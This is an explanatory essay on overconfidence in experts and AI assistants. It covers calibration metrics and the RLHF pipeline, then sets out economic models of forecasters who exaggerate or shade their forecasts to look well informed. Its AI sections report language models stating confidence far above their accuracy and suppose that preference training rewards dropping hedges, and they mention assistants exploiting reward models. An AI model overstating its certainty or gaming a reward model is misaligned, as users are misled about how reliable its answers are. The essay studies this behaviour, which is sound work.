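# Do Experts and AI Assistants Overstate Their Confidence to Look Well Informed?

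## What does it mean for an expert or an AI to be overconfident?

An adviser is overconfident when they express more confidence in their advice than its accuracy justifies. A forecaster is overconfident if it rains on only 70% of the days for which they give a 90% chance of rain, and so is a doctor who says "almost certainly" and is wrong a third of the time. People now also call AI assistants such as ChatGPT overconfident. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text.

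Advisers can be overconfident by honest mistake, if they think their evidence is better than it is, or because they benefit from overstating their confidence. Economists have modelled experts who want people to think them well informed. In some models the expert exaggerates, and in others the expert is cautious. The question also applies to AI assistants because developers train them partly on people's judgements of which answer is better, and those people may like an answer that sounds sure.

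### Calibration

An expert or AI is well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often the answers given with that confidence are right. In the usual example, given by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration can only be tested over many answers. One wrong answer at 90% confidence proves little, since about one in ten such answers would be wrong even with perfect calibration.

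Take an assistant that answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right. Its confidence runs 20 points above its accuracy, and a user who trusted the 90% would meet three times as many errors as expected. Most advisers use several levels of confidence, though, so researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, measure the gap in each group, and average the gaps with larger groups counting for more. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

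ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the same assistant also gave 60 answers at 70% and 40 answers at 50%.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 | 10.0 |
| 70% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 | 2.0 |

The last column adds up to 13.5 points, which papers usually write as an ECE of 0.135. The 50% answers were right more often than the assistant's confidence implied, but they still raise the ECE because the formula uses the size of each gap and ignores its direction. A high ECE therefore shows that confidence and accuracy differ, but not whether the assistant is overconfident or underconfident. Average confidence here is 76% and overall accuracy is 66.5%, so the net overconfidence is only 9.5 points.

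### Calibrated and useless

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) uses this kind of constant forecast to argue that calibration cannot be the only test of quality, because more refined predictions let people fit their decisions to their own needs.

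In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) give the example of a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but they have different Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second scores 0.25.

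The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score, which measures how far the forecasts are from the actual frequencies, and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. Foster and Hart also consider a forecaster who says 75% on odd days, when it always rains, and 25% on even days, when it never does. This forecaster has a refinement score of 0, because the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly, and a calibration score of 1/16. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 25 points, compared with zero for the forecaster who says 50% every day, but anyone planning a picnic should prefer the miscalibrated forecaster because those forecasts show which days will be dry.

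The missing ability is telling right answers from wrong ones, which is called discrimination or, in psychology, metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. The assistant in the table scores about 0.55 because the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right only slightly more often than those it gives with 50% confidence.

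Relabelling those three groups as 70%, 65% and 60% reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.55. Calibration is therefore easier to repair than discrimination, which relabelling cannot supply if the groups lack it. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can repair calibration without hindsight, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that got the same forecast. In the long run, this removes the calibration part of the error.

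*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) distinguishes poor calibration, which leads a user to misread a confidence score, from zero sensitivity, which means the score carries no information about whether an answer is correct. Real systems have some of both problems. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) show that on multiple-choice questions, the confidence of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had a respectable AUROC of 0.778 but exceeded the model's accuracy.

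### An extreme forecast need not be overconfident

The forecaster who alternates between 100% and 0% makes the boldest forecasts possible but is not overconfident. The one who says 75% and 25% is bolder than the 50% forecaster but still too timid. So to judge whether forecasters are overconfident, we have to compare their boldness with the evidence behind it, and the economic models provide terms for that comparison.

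The prior is what everyone believes before the expert's private evidence arrives. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2% next year, but an economist has seen exporters' unpublished order books, which on their own point to 4%. The posterior is the belief after combining the prior with this evidence, each weighted by its precision. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a signal with smaller errors counts for more. If the order books are as precise as the common view, the posterior forecast is 3%, halfway between the two. If they are three times as precise, they get three quarters of the weight, and the posterior forecast is 3.5%.

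An economist whose evidence supports a forecast of 3% but who announces 3.5% is exaggerating, because the announced forecast is further above the prior than the evidence warrants. Announcing 2.5%, which is too close to the prior, would be shading. A listener can't tell from the 3.5% forecast alone that the economist is exaggerating, since a better-informed economist would honestly announce the same number. An economist who exaggerates presents their evidence as more precise than it is, so the wish to look well informed might lead to exaggeration. The formal models address whether exaggerating works once listeners expect it.

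The difference shows only over many forecasts. In years when the exaggerating economist predicts 3.5% growth, actual growth will average 3%. We still can't tell the motive from the record, because an economist who sincerely overrated the order books would have the same one. Apparent bad judgement may also be a sensible response to rewards. Steyvers and Peters point out that apparent over- or underconfidence in people can be mathematically optimal, given what the person gains or loses from each kind of error.

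### Where a language model shows its confidence

With a language model there is a further complication, because its confidence appears in at least three forms.

Token probability is the probability a model assigns to the words of an answer. The model writes in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, which makes long answers look doubtful, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.36 and a length-adjusted score of 0.6.

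Stated confidence is a level that the model writes out, such as "90%", usually because the prompt asks for one. The model generates this number the same way it generates other text, so the number need not match the token probabilities.

Hedges are words that weaken a claim ("I think"), and boosters are words that strengthen it ("certainly"). Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) call them weakeners and strengtheners in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They showed 25 people hard trivia questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on replies with boosters nearly 90% of the time and chose to look up hedged answers about 90% of the time. They trusted plain statements such as "The answer is" as much as replies with boosters, so even an answer with neither hedges nor boosters sounds sure.

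Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that these signals are not interchangeable and that users see only the text. One reason the signals disagree is that token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, which is not the same as how likely it is to be true. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change alone affected whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE. Any claim that a model has 70% confidence in an answer therefore depends on how that confidence was measured.

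Stated confidence and token probability also diverge on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, and the models got 16% to 29% right. Their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions. On easier tests, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability, so the large gap is not a fixed trait of these models.

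Hedges are the hardest to interpret because "probably" has no agreed numerical value. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that the same marker accompanies substantially different internal confidence on different sets of questions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 30 models and 10 tasks, found that the confidence a model expresses in language agrees only weakly with its internal signals on individual answers. It calls linguistic confidence a "lossy confidence channel", which seems fair because some information does get through.

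### How preference training works

After its initial training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant in stages, and preference training is the stage that fits the model to people's taste. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already had the main parts of this method. People picked the best of four responses, and their choices guided the training. The standard account of how assistants are trained is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who built OpenAI's InstructGPT.

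They first trained the model to imitate answers that hired contractors had written. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer. Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time.

Next, the developers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. They fitted it so that the difference between two answers' scores equals the log odds that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. A rater therefore has a 73% chance of preferring an answer that scores one point higher, and an 88% chance if it scores two points higher.

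Finally, they optimised the assistant against the reward model. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process drifts towards text that exploits flaws in the reward model, so the developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = reward − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

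The number β sets how strong the penalty is. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train directly on the pairs without a separate reward model.

An assistant could learn to sound confident because raters prefer confident answers. Suppose raters pick the plain version of an answer over the hedged version 62% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. The plain version then scores about half a point higher. Fully optimising the objective would multiply the odds of plain over hedged by e^(0.5/β), which is nearly 150 when β is 0.1, so a mild preference among raters could lead the assistant to leave out hedges almost every time. Real training may not go that far, and raters who checked the facts might reward a hedge on a wrong answer, so the size of the effect needs to be measured.

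Preference training does not always make models bolder, either. Ouyang and colleagues complained that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. When they instructed their models to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, the preference-trained versions tended to give uninformative answers rather than confident falsehoods.

Preference training is also only one part of how an assistant is trained. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it beside instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and verifiable-reward training, in which a program checks whether the answer is right and no one rates its wording. He describes the preference stage as largely about style and tastes that are hard to quantify, and hedging fits that description.

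Raters who favour sure-sounding answers may create the same incentive for an AI assistant that experts have in the economic models. This is at least plausible, because Zhou and colleagues found signs of a bias against hedged answers in the data that developers use for preference training. The comparison holds if training keeps whatever the raters reward, even if the assistant does not want a reputation.

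Even if the incentive exists, it may not explain why models become less well calibrated in training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before instruction tuning and preference training, and less so afterwards. The raters' taste is one possible cause. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense name others, including benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses no points by guessing and might be right.

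## When does wanting to look well informed make a forecaster exaggerate?

The wish to look well informed can push a forecaster towards boldness or caution. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, developed a theory of each using the same statistical model. In the first theory, forecasters want the market to think well of their information, and they are tempted to shade their forecasts towards caution. In the second, they compete for a prize for the closest forecast, and they exaggerate. Other economists explained exaggeration differently, by assuming that experts know how good they are.

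### The honest forecast

Take again the economist who has seen the exporters' order books. Growth next year is an unknown number x. Everyone's prior belief about x follows a normal distribution with mean m = 2% and precision v. The economist also sees a private signal s = 4%, which equals true growth plus a random error, and the precision of the signal is t. Let t = v = 1, so that the prior and the signal each have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The economist's posterior mean is

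honest forecast = m + [t/(t+v)] × (s − m)

which here is 3%, as before. The economist still isn't sure. Their belief about growth is now a normal distribution around 3% with precision t + v = 2, or a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

Nobody can predict the error of an honest forecast from the forecast itself. When honest economists forecast 3% growth, growth averages 3%. But honest forecasts vary less than growth does. In this example the variance of growth is 1 and the variance of honest forecasts is only 0.5, so forecasters tend to guess too low in booms and too high in slumps. This pattern shows only that the forecasters' evidence is incomplete, though Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the popular press often mistakes it for herding.

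### Why an expert might play safe

In the first theory, more talented economists receive signals with smaller errors. Neither the economist nor the audience knows how talented this economist is, so t is now the precision to expect from someone of unknown talent. The economist announces a forecast, and the audience revises its opinion of the economist's talent after seeing actual growth. The economist cares only about that opinion. Economists call this reputational cheap talk because the forecast affects the forecaster only through what the audience concludes from it.

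The honest forecast is the most accurate one available, so honesty would be the best policy if the audience had committed itself to judging forecasters by the distance between forecast and outcome. But a sensible audience wants to know how good the private signal was, and the forecast is partly based on the prior, which everybody already had. The audience therefore removes the prior's influence. If it believes the economist is honest and hears a forecast of 3%, it infers a signal of 4% and compares that with actual growth.

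This is bad for the economist, who expects growth of 3% and therefore expects the inferred signal to be one point too high. A signal of 3% would look better. An honest economist with that signal would forecast 2.5%, so this economist forecasts 2.5% too. The expected squared gap between the inferred signal and actual growth is then 0.5, the smallest the economist can achieve, compared with 1.5 for a forecast of 3%.

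In general, the economist wants the audience to infer a signal equal to the honest forecast, and gets there by applying the honest formula twice:

shaded forecast = m + [t/(t+v)]² × (s − m)

The weight on the private signal falls from ½ to ¼. A signal above the prior has probably benefited from a positive error, and an economist who knows this removes the expected error before the audience can find it. This requires both a prior and a noisy signal. If the signal were perfect, or if nobody had any prior idea about growth, the honest forecast would equal the signal and there would be no expected error to remove.

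Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters are still tempted to exaggerate when the audience judges a longer record of several forecasts together, and also when official figures measure growth with some error.

### What happens once the audience expects shading

Suppose the naive audience learns that economists shade their forecasts, and now infers a 4% signal from a forecast of 2.5%. The economist would again prefer it to infer 3%, and so is tempted to announce 2.25%. Once the audience adjusts to that, the tempting forecast is 2.125%, and so on down towards 2%, where the forecast contains no private information.

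The same argument rules out any equilibrium in which the audience can recover the exact signal. An equilibrium is a situation in which the economist has no better way to report and the audience reads the reports correctly. In one equilibrium, the economist always says the same thing and the audience ignores it. In a more useful one, the economist reports only a direction, "high" if the signal is above 2% and "low" if it is below.

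The forecast still shows whether the economist's signal was above or below 2%, because the economist has no reason to lie about that. Someone with a signal above 2% thinks growth will more likely than not exceed 2%, and the audience thinks better of people who said "high" when growth turns out high. The dividing line between "high" and "low" has to be at the prior of 2%. If it were at 3%, an economist with a signal of 3.1% would expect growth of only 2.55% and would rather say "low".

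The audience can translate the two words into numbers:

forecast = m ± √(2t / [πv(t+v)])

With t = v = 1, "high" means 2.56% and "low" means 1.44%. These forecasts are unbiased, because growth averages 2.56% after the economist says "high". They are also coarse, because an economist with a signal of 4% and another with a signal of 2.2% both say "high", though their honest forecasts would have been 3% and 2.1%.

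A report of only "high" or "low" gives the audience less information than an honest forecast would. Before any forecast, the variance of the audience's belief about growth is 1. An honest forecast would reduce it to 0.5, while the one-word report reduces it only to 0.68. That is 2/π, or about 64%, of the reduction from an honest forecast, whatever the values of t and v. So wanting to be thought a good forecaster makes people worse forecasters, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call a paradox. They also cite, as an irony, a 1995 article in The Economist about London dustmen who had forecast key economic variables surprisingly well.

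Forecasters can still shade their forecasts in practice. Some audiences take forecasts at face value, and a forecaster who also cares about accuracy for its own sake has a reason to stop before reaching 2%, so the bias can settle partway. In either case, wanting to look well informed in this sense does not produce systematic exaggeration.

### Winner takes all

Contests are different because the organisers decide in advance how to reward forecasters. The Wall Street Journal, for example, has run a twice-yearly survey of forecasters and typically writes about the most accurate one. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that people have limited attention and find it easier to remember who came first. A fully attentive public would ignore the ranking and look at the size of every forecaster's error.

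In their contest there is a very large number of forecasters, all with equally precise signals. The prize goes to the closest forecast, and forecasters who tie share it. With so many competitors, only a forecast that is exactly right can win. The expected prize from announcing c is therefore

(chance that growth equals c, given the signal) ÷ (share of rivals who also announce c when growth equals c)

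The numerator of this fraction is largest at the honest forecast of 3%. The forecaster would also like few others to be right, and the denominator is largest at the prior of 2%, because honest rivals all lean towards the prior and many of them are right when growth is close to 2%.

Suppose all the rivals are honest and our economist raises the forecast from 3% to 3.1%. The chance of being exactly right falls by only 1%, because the belief curve is nearly flat around its peak, while the number of rivals to share the prize with falls by 10%. The expected prize therefore rises, and it keeps rising until the forecast reaches 4%. There, the chance of being right is 63% lower than at 3%, but there are 78% fewer winners to share with, so the expected prize is about 1.65 times as large. The best reply to honest rivals in this example is to announce the raw signal of 4% and ignore the prior.

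To find where this ends, let the rivals put a weight A on their own signals, where the honest weight is t/(t+v). When growth is c, their forecasts centre on m + A(c − m) with variance A²/t. Taking logarithms of the fraction above and leaving out constants gives

log prize = −½(t+v)(c − h)² + ½t[(1−A)²/A²](c − m)²

where h is the honest forecast. The first term pulls the economist towards the honest forecast and the second pushes them away from the prior. When the first term dominates, the best choice of c puts this weight on the signal:

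B = t / [t + v − t(1−A)²/A²]

Honest rivals have A = ½, which makes B equal to 1, the announcement of 4% found above. But the rivals can reason in the same way. As they exaggerate too, they spread out, the crowd around 2% thins, and there is less to gain from standing apart. In equilibrium everyone uses the same weight, so A = B = C, and the equation reduces to vC² + tC − t = 0, with the solution

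C = (√(t² + 4vt) − t) / 2v

With t = v = 1, the weight C is 0.618, and the economist announces 3.24%. C is always higher than the honest weight, t/(t+v). Substituting the honest weight into the left side of the quadratic gives −tv²/(t+v)², which is negative, and the left side rises with C, so the solution must be higher. C also stays below 1, so even in a contest no forecaster ignores the prior completely.

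Poorly informed forecasters exaggerate the most, relative to what they know. The table shows what an economist with a 4% signal would announce when the prior is 2% and v = 1.

| Precision of signal (t) | Honest | Shaded, for a naive audience | Contest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.18% | 2.02% | 2.54% |
| 1 | 3.00% | 2.50% | 3.24% |
| 9 | 3.80% | 3.62% | 3.82% |

The contest triples a forecast's distance from the prior when the forecaster's signal is weak, but hardly changes it when the signal is strong. As the signals become worthless, honest forecasts would all approach 2%, but forecasts in a contest would spread out as widely as growth itself varies, even though the forecasters know nothing that the public doesn't. A wide range of forecasts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters have much private information.

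In the contest, unlike in reputational cheap talk, an audience that knows the rule can recover the 4% signal from the 3.24% forecast, so no information is lost. The forecast misleads only those who take it at face value, and they will find high forecasts too high on average. If forecasters shaded their forecasts instead, high forecasts would be too low on average. Economists look for this difference when they test real forecasters for exaggeration.

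### A forecaster with both motives

Most professional forecasters presumably want a reputation and also want to come first. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, put both motives into one payoff. They measure the reputational loss by the expected squared gap between the inferred signal and the outcome, and they write θ for the strength of the reputational motive relative to the contest motive. With t = v = 1, the equilibrium weight on the signal is

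(√(5 − 4θ) − 1) / 2

At θ = 0, only the contest matters, and the economist announces 3.24%, as before. At θ = ½, the economist shades the forecast to 2.73%. The announcement approaches 2% as θ nears 1. Above 1, no informative rule of this kind remains, so forecasts become coarse again.

The forecast is honest only at θ = ¼, where the two distortions cancel out. Marinovic and colleagues call this a knife-edge case. An unbiased record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has no strategic motives. The shading persists in equilibrium here, unlike in the pure reputation model, because the contest gives the forecaster a direct stake in the number announced.

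### Experts who know how good they are

The shading result assumes that forecasters know no more about their talent than the audience does. Ottaviani and Sørensen say this becomes questionable over time, since forecasters who misreport will learn about their own precision faster than the audience can. Removing the assumption can reverse the result.

To see why, start with how far honest forecasts stray from the prior. An honest forecast moves from m by t/(t+v) times the distance between signal and prior. The variance of the signal is 1/v + 1/t, or (t+v)/(vt), so

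variance of honest forecasts = [t/(t+v)]² × (t+v)/(vt) = t / [v(t+v)]

The variance of an economist's forecasts rises with t, because people with better information change their minds more when they get it, while people with poor information stay near the prior. With v = 1, the variance is 0.75 for a good economist with t = 3 and 0.25 for a poor one with t = ⅓.

Suppose an audience thinks the economist is equally likely to be either type, believes that both types are honest, and never finds out what growth was. If it hears a forecast of 2%, it will put the chance that this is the good economist at 37%. If it hears 3.5%, it will put the chance at 92%. The higher number follows because a bold forecast suggests that the expert knows something, while reporting no news makes an expert look ignorant.

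This argument requires economists to know how good their own signals are. Poor economists' raw signals vary more than those of good economists, with a variance of 4 against 1.33 in this example, because they contain more noise. Poor economists' forecasts stay close to 2% because they know their signals are poor and discount them. If economists couldn't tell good signals from bad, an extreme forecast would suggest a large error, so they would want to hide extreme signals. Marinovic and colleagues make this point about their own model, in which forecasters who cared only about reputation would report the prior if nobody ever saw the outcome.

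Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, studied a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to appear to be a fast learner. At first, the manager exaggerates their own information. A move that is too large loses money, so if managers care about that at all, a large move is easier to justify for someone whose information really is good. If exaggerating lost no money, every manager would make the boldest possible move, and observers would soon learn nothing from boldness.

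Exaggeration is much safer in their model because the market cannot check forecasts against the true state of the world. Once the audience can compare a forecast with the outcome, or with what other forecasters said, forecasters again have the reputation model's motive to be cautious, which counteracts their motive to exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen judge that forecasters who care about absolute accuracy will play it safe if they don't know their ability and exaggerate if they know it well enough.

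Later in the project, Prendergast and Stole's manager becomes too reluctant to change the investment when new information arrives. The manager still wants to look well informed, but while a large first move suggests good information, a large second move suggests that the first one was a mistake.

Suppose the two economists with t = 3 and t = ⅓ each receive a second signal about the same growth figure, as precise as their first. The variance of the honest revision is 1/(v+t) − 1/(v+2t), which is 0.11 for the good economist and 0.15 for the poor one, although the good economist's first move was typically much larger. Someone who wants to pass for the good economist should therefore make a large first move and then keep the forecast unchanged, even when the new evidence calls for a revision.

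This second half of the result depends on the able and the less able learning at a similar pace. If able people's information improves faster, a change of mind can be a sign of ability. Whether young people are the bold ones also depends on the set-up. If a career consists of separate forecasts, each with its own outcome, newcomers who don't yet know their talent should be cautious and veterans bold, the reverse of Prendergast and Stole's prediction. In their model, young managers are bold because the same manager repeatedly makes public decisions about the same unchanging thing.

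Forecasters who know their own ability do not always exaggerate. *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (Trueman, 1994) is an early model of stock analysts who have private information about their own ability. These analysts tend to release earnings forecasts closer to prior expectations than their information justifies. They also release forecasts similar to those other analysts have already announced, even when their own information gives them no good reason to. They may be cautious because companies publish their earnings, so an analyst who makes a bold forecast on weak evidence is likely to be caught. Ottaviani and Sørensen also cite an unpublished model by Eric Zitzewitz in which forecasters have information about their own ability but exaggerate. In that model, the market grades them with a simple statistical technique, so the effect of self-knowledge seems to depend on how the audience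 grades forecasts.

### Contests in probabilities

When forecasters give a probability rather than a quantity such as a growth rate, exaggerating means moving it towards 0% or 100%. The standard way to encourage honesty is to pay them using a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found that forecasters who are paid this way but also want to outperform each other should typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

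Even a contest between two forecasters can reward exaggeration. Both believe that rain has a 70% chance, and the one with the better Brier score wins. If both report 70%, they tie, and a coin toss gives each a 50% chance of winning. If one reports 71% instead, that person wins whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time. The change worsens their expected Brier score only from 0.2100 to 0.2101, but raises their chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

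The advantage comes only from reporting a higher chance of rain than the rival, however small the difference. Against a rival who says 70%, a report of 99% wins as often as one of 71%, while a report of 69% wins only when it stays dry, which happens 30% of the time. If both forecasters care only about winning, each has a reason to go just above the other until both say 100%, and neither can gain by backing down. Each then has the same 50% chance of winning as when both were honest, but a person planning a picnic now has two forecasts of certain rain for a day with a 30% chance of staying dry.

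Forecasters are more tempted to exaggerate when they have more competitors. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a group who all believe that an event has a 90% chance. If all n forecasters report 90%, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one reports 95% and the rest report 90%, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, so in a group of ten their chance of winning rises from 10% to 90%.

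Such contests can also fail to find the best forecaster. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and three forecasters report 50%, 100% and 0%. One of the last two will get a perfect score, so the first can't win despite reporting the correct probability. Over many events, an honest forecaster's accuracy is more likely to show in the scores. But Witkowski and colleagues point out that well-known competitions, including the geopolitical forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, have picked their top forecasters by total score, which still gives forecasters an incentive to gamble.

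Lichtendahl and Winkler conclude that competition can make well-calibrated forecasters appear overconfident. Both people in the rain example have accurate beliefs, but anyone checking their records would find them overconfident by 30 points. A listener who understands the incentive can correct for it, as long as forecasters with higher beliefs still give higher reports. If everyone with a belief above 50% says 100%, the listener can't do this, because a forecaster who thinks 55% and one who thinks 95% give the same report.

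### Following others and contradicting them

An expert's standing also depends on what other experts have already said. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modelled two managers who make investment decisions one after the other and care only about looking well informed. As Marinovic and colleagues explain, the key assumption is that well-informed people tend to see the same thing, so their signals agree more often than the truth alone would explain. If the second manager disagrees with the first, the audience suspects that at least one of them has poor information. The second manager therefore copies the first and ignores their own signal. Nobody learns anything from the second decision, even though the second manager may have had better information. This herding differs from the behaviour of a single forecaster facing a naive audience, who has no one to copy and shades towards the prior.

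Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, found the opposite. The decision makers in her model also care about reputation, but they contradict the prior and other people's recommendations too often. Agreeing with the public view does little to show that a person has private information, and following an adviser may suggest that the person needed the advice. Some decision makers refuse to consult advisers, even though the advice is free. Advisers then have a reason to distort their recommendations, even if they care only about a good outcome.

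Rivalry between experts can have a similar effect. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2025) models experts who measure their worth by comparison with each other. In this model, a stronger expert may misreport to differ from a weaker one. This makes it harder for an evaluator to tell how good each expert is, which protects the stronger expert's lead.

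### Which assumptions lead to exaggeration

Nearly all of these experts want to look good, so that wish alone does not determine whether they exaggerate. They exaggerate when they know their own ability and the audience cannot check the truth, or when a prize goes to whoever comes closest. They shade their forecasts when the audience tries to infer the signal behind a forecast and can compare that signal with the outcome.

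| Model | Does the expert know their own ability? | What the audience observes | What earns the reward | Predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottaviani and Sørensen, naive audience | No | Forecast and outcome | Being thought talented | Shading (2.5% in the example) |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen, audience that expects strategy | No | Forecast and outcome | Being thought talented | Unbiased but coarse ("high" or "low") |
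| Ottaviani and Sørensen, contest | Yes, and all are equally able | Who came closest | Coming first | Exaggeration (3.24% in the example) |
| Prendergast and Stole, early decisions | Yes | Decisions but not the truth | Being thought a fast learner | Exaggeration |
| Prendergast and Stole, later decisions | Yes | Decisions but not the truth | Being thought a fast learner | Too little change |
| Trueman | Yes | Forecasts and earnings | Being thought able | Shading, and copying other analysts |
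| Lichtendahl and Winkler | Not at issue | Stated probabilities and outcome | A good score and beating a rival | Exaggeration towards 0% or 100% |

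## Why do experts so rarely say "I don't know"?

In the models so far, every forecaster has some private evidence, even if it is poor. But an adviser may have learned nothing at all, and admitting this can count against them. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, quote the basketball executive Daryl Morey, whose interviewers at the consulting firm McKinsey complained that he was not certain enough in his opinions. They also quote the economist Steven Levitt, who could count on one hand the times he had heard someone in a company say "I don't know" in front of their boss when asked something they might be expected to answer. These are only anecdotes, but Backus and Little built a model to explain such behaviour and to find out what kind of check on experts would change it.

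### Good experts, bad experts and unanswerable questions

The published version, *I Don't Know* (2020), uses the example of a regulator who must decide how strictly to limit emissions of a chemical and asks an expert whether it is harmful or safe. Good experts can understand the scientific literature and learn the answer if it is there, while bad experts never learn it. An expert without an answer may therefore be a bad one, or a good one facing a question that nobody can answer yet.

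Experts know whether they are good or bad, but the regulator doesn't. When good experts have no answer, they know the question is unanswerable, because otherwise they would have found the answer. Bad experts who have no answer can't tell whether the question is unanswerable or they failed to find the answer.

The regulator picks a level of strictness between 0, which is ideal for a safe chemical, and 1, ideal for a harmful one. The loss is the squared distance from the ideal, so the best choice equals the probability that the chemical is harmful. An honest "I don't know" is useful because it leads the regulator to a moderate rule, while a bluff pushes the rule towards one extreme.

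Suppose that half of all experts are good, that 20% of such questions are answerable, and that the chemical has a 60% chance of being harmful. Of 100 experts, 10 will know the answer, and the other 90 will be 40 good experts and 50 bad ones.

### Why checking the answer is not enough

Assume for now that experts care only about their reputation, meaning how likely the regulator thinks they are to be good. Suppose also that everyone is honest and that the regulator eventually finds out whether the chemical is harmful.

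An expert who says "I don't know" must be one of the 90, of whom 40 are good, so their reputation falls from 50% to 44%. If g is the share of good experts and e is the share of answerable questions, the general formula is

reputation after "I don't know" = g(1 − e) / [g(1 − e) + 1 − g]

Now suppose one of the 90 claims to know that the chemical is harmful. There is a 60% chance that the claim is right, in which case the regulator will take the expert for one of the 10 who knew, with a reputation of 100%. If the claim is wrong, the regulator will realise that the expert was guessing. But good experts guess no better than bad ones on an unanswerable question, so the regulator learns only that the expert was uninformed. It would have learned the same from "I don't know", so the expert's reputation is again 44%.

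| What the uninformed expert says | If the chemical is harmful (60%) | If it is safe (40%) | Average reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| "It is harmful" | 100% | 44% | 78% |

Guessing never leaves the expert worse off than saying "I don't know", and it sometimes leaves them much better off. This is true whatever the three probabilities are, so Backus and Little conclude that checking the answer can never make such experts admit ignorance.

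Once the regulator expects guessing, a correct answer is less impressive. In the resulting equilibrium, 62% of the uninformed experts say "harmful" and 38% say "safe". A correct answer raises an expert's reputation only to 53% or 57%, depending on the answer. Guessing still leads to an average reputation of 49%, which is better than 44%.

This advice helps the regulator very little. After hearing "harmful", they should raise the probability of harm only from 60% to 64%, because most of the people who say it are guessing and the regulator can't tell which 10 experts know the answer. Honest advice would have reduced the regulator's expected loss from 0.24 to 0.216, but this advice reduces it by only about a tenth as much.

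### What does a wrong answer prove?

This argument depends on what the regulator concludes from a wrong answer. If everyone is honest, nobody gives a wrong answer, so the regulator has no experience to go on. Game theorists call a conclusion drawn from an event that should never happen an off-path belief. Their usual rules allow almost any such belief, including that anyone who gives a wrong answer must be a bad expert.

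If experts expected this, some of them would admit when they don't know. Suppose 80% of experts are good rather than 50%. An expert who admits not knowing then has a reputation of 76%, while one who guesses has a 60% chance of a reputation of 100% and a 40% chance of a reputation of zero, for an average of 60%. In the original example, experts would still do better by guessing, which gives an average reputation of 60%, compared with 44% for admitting they don't know.

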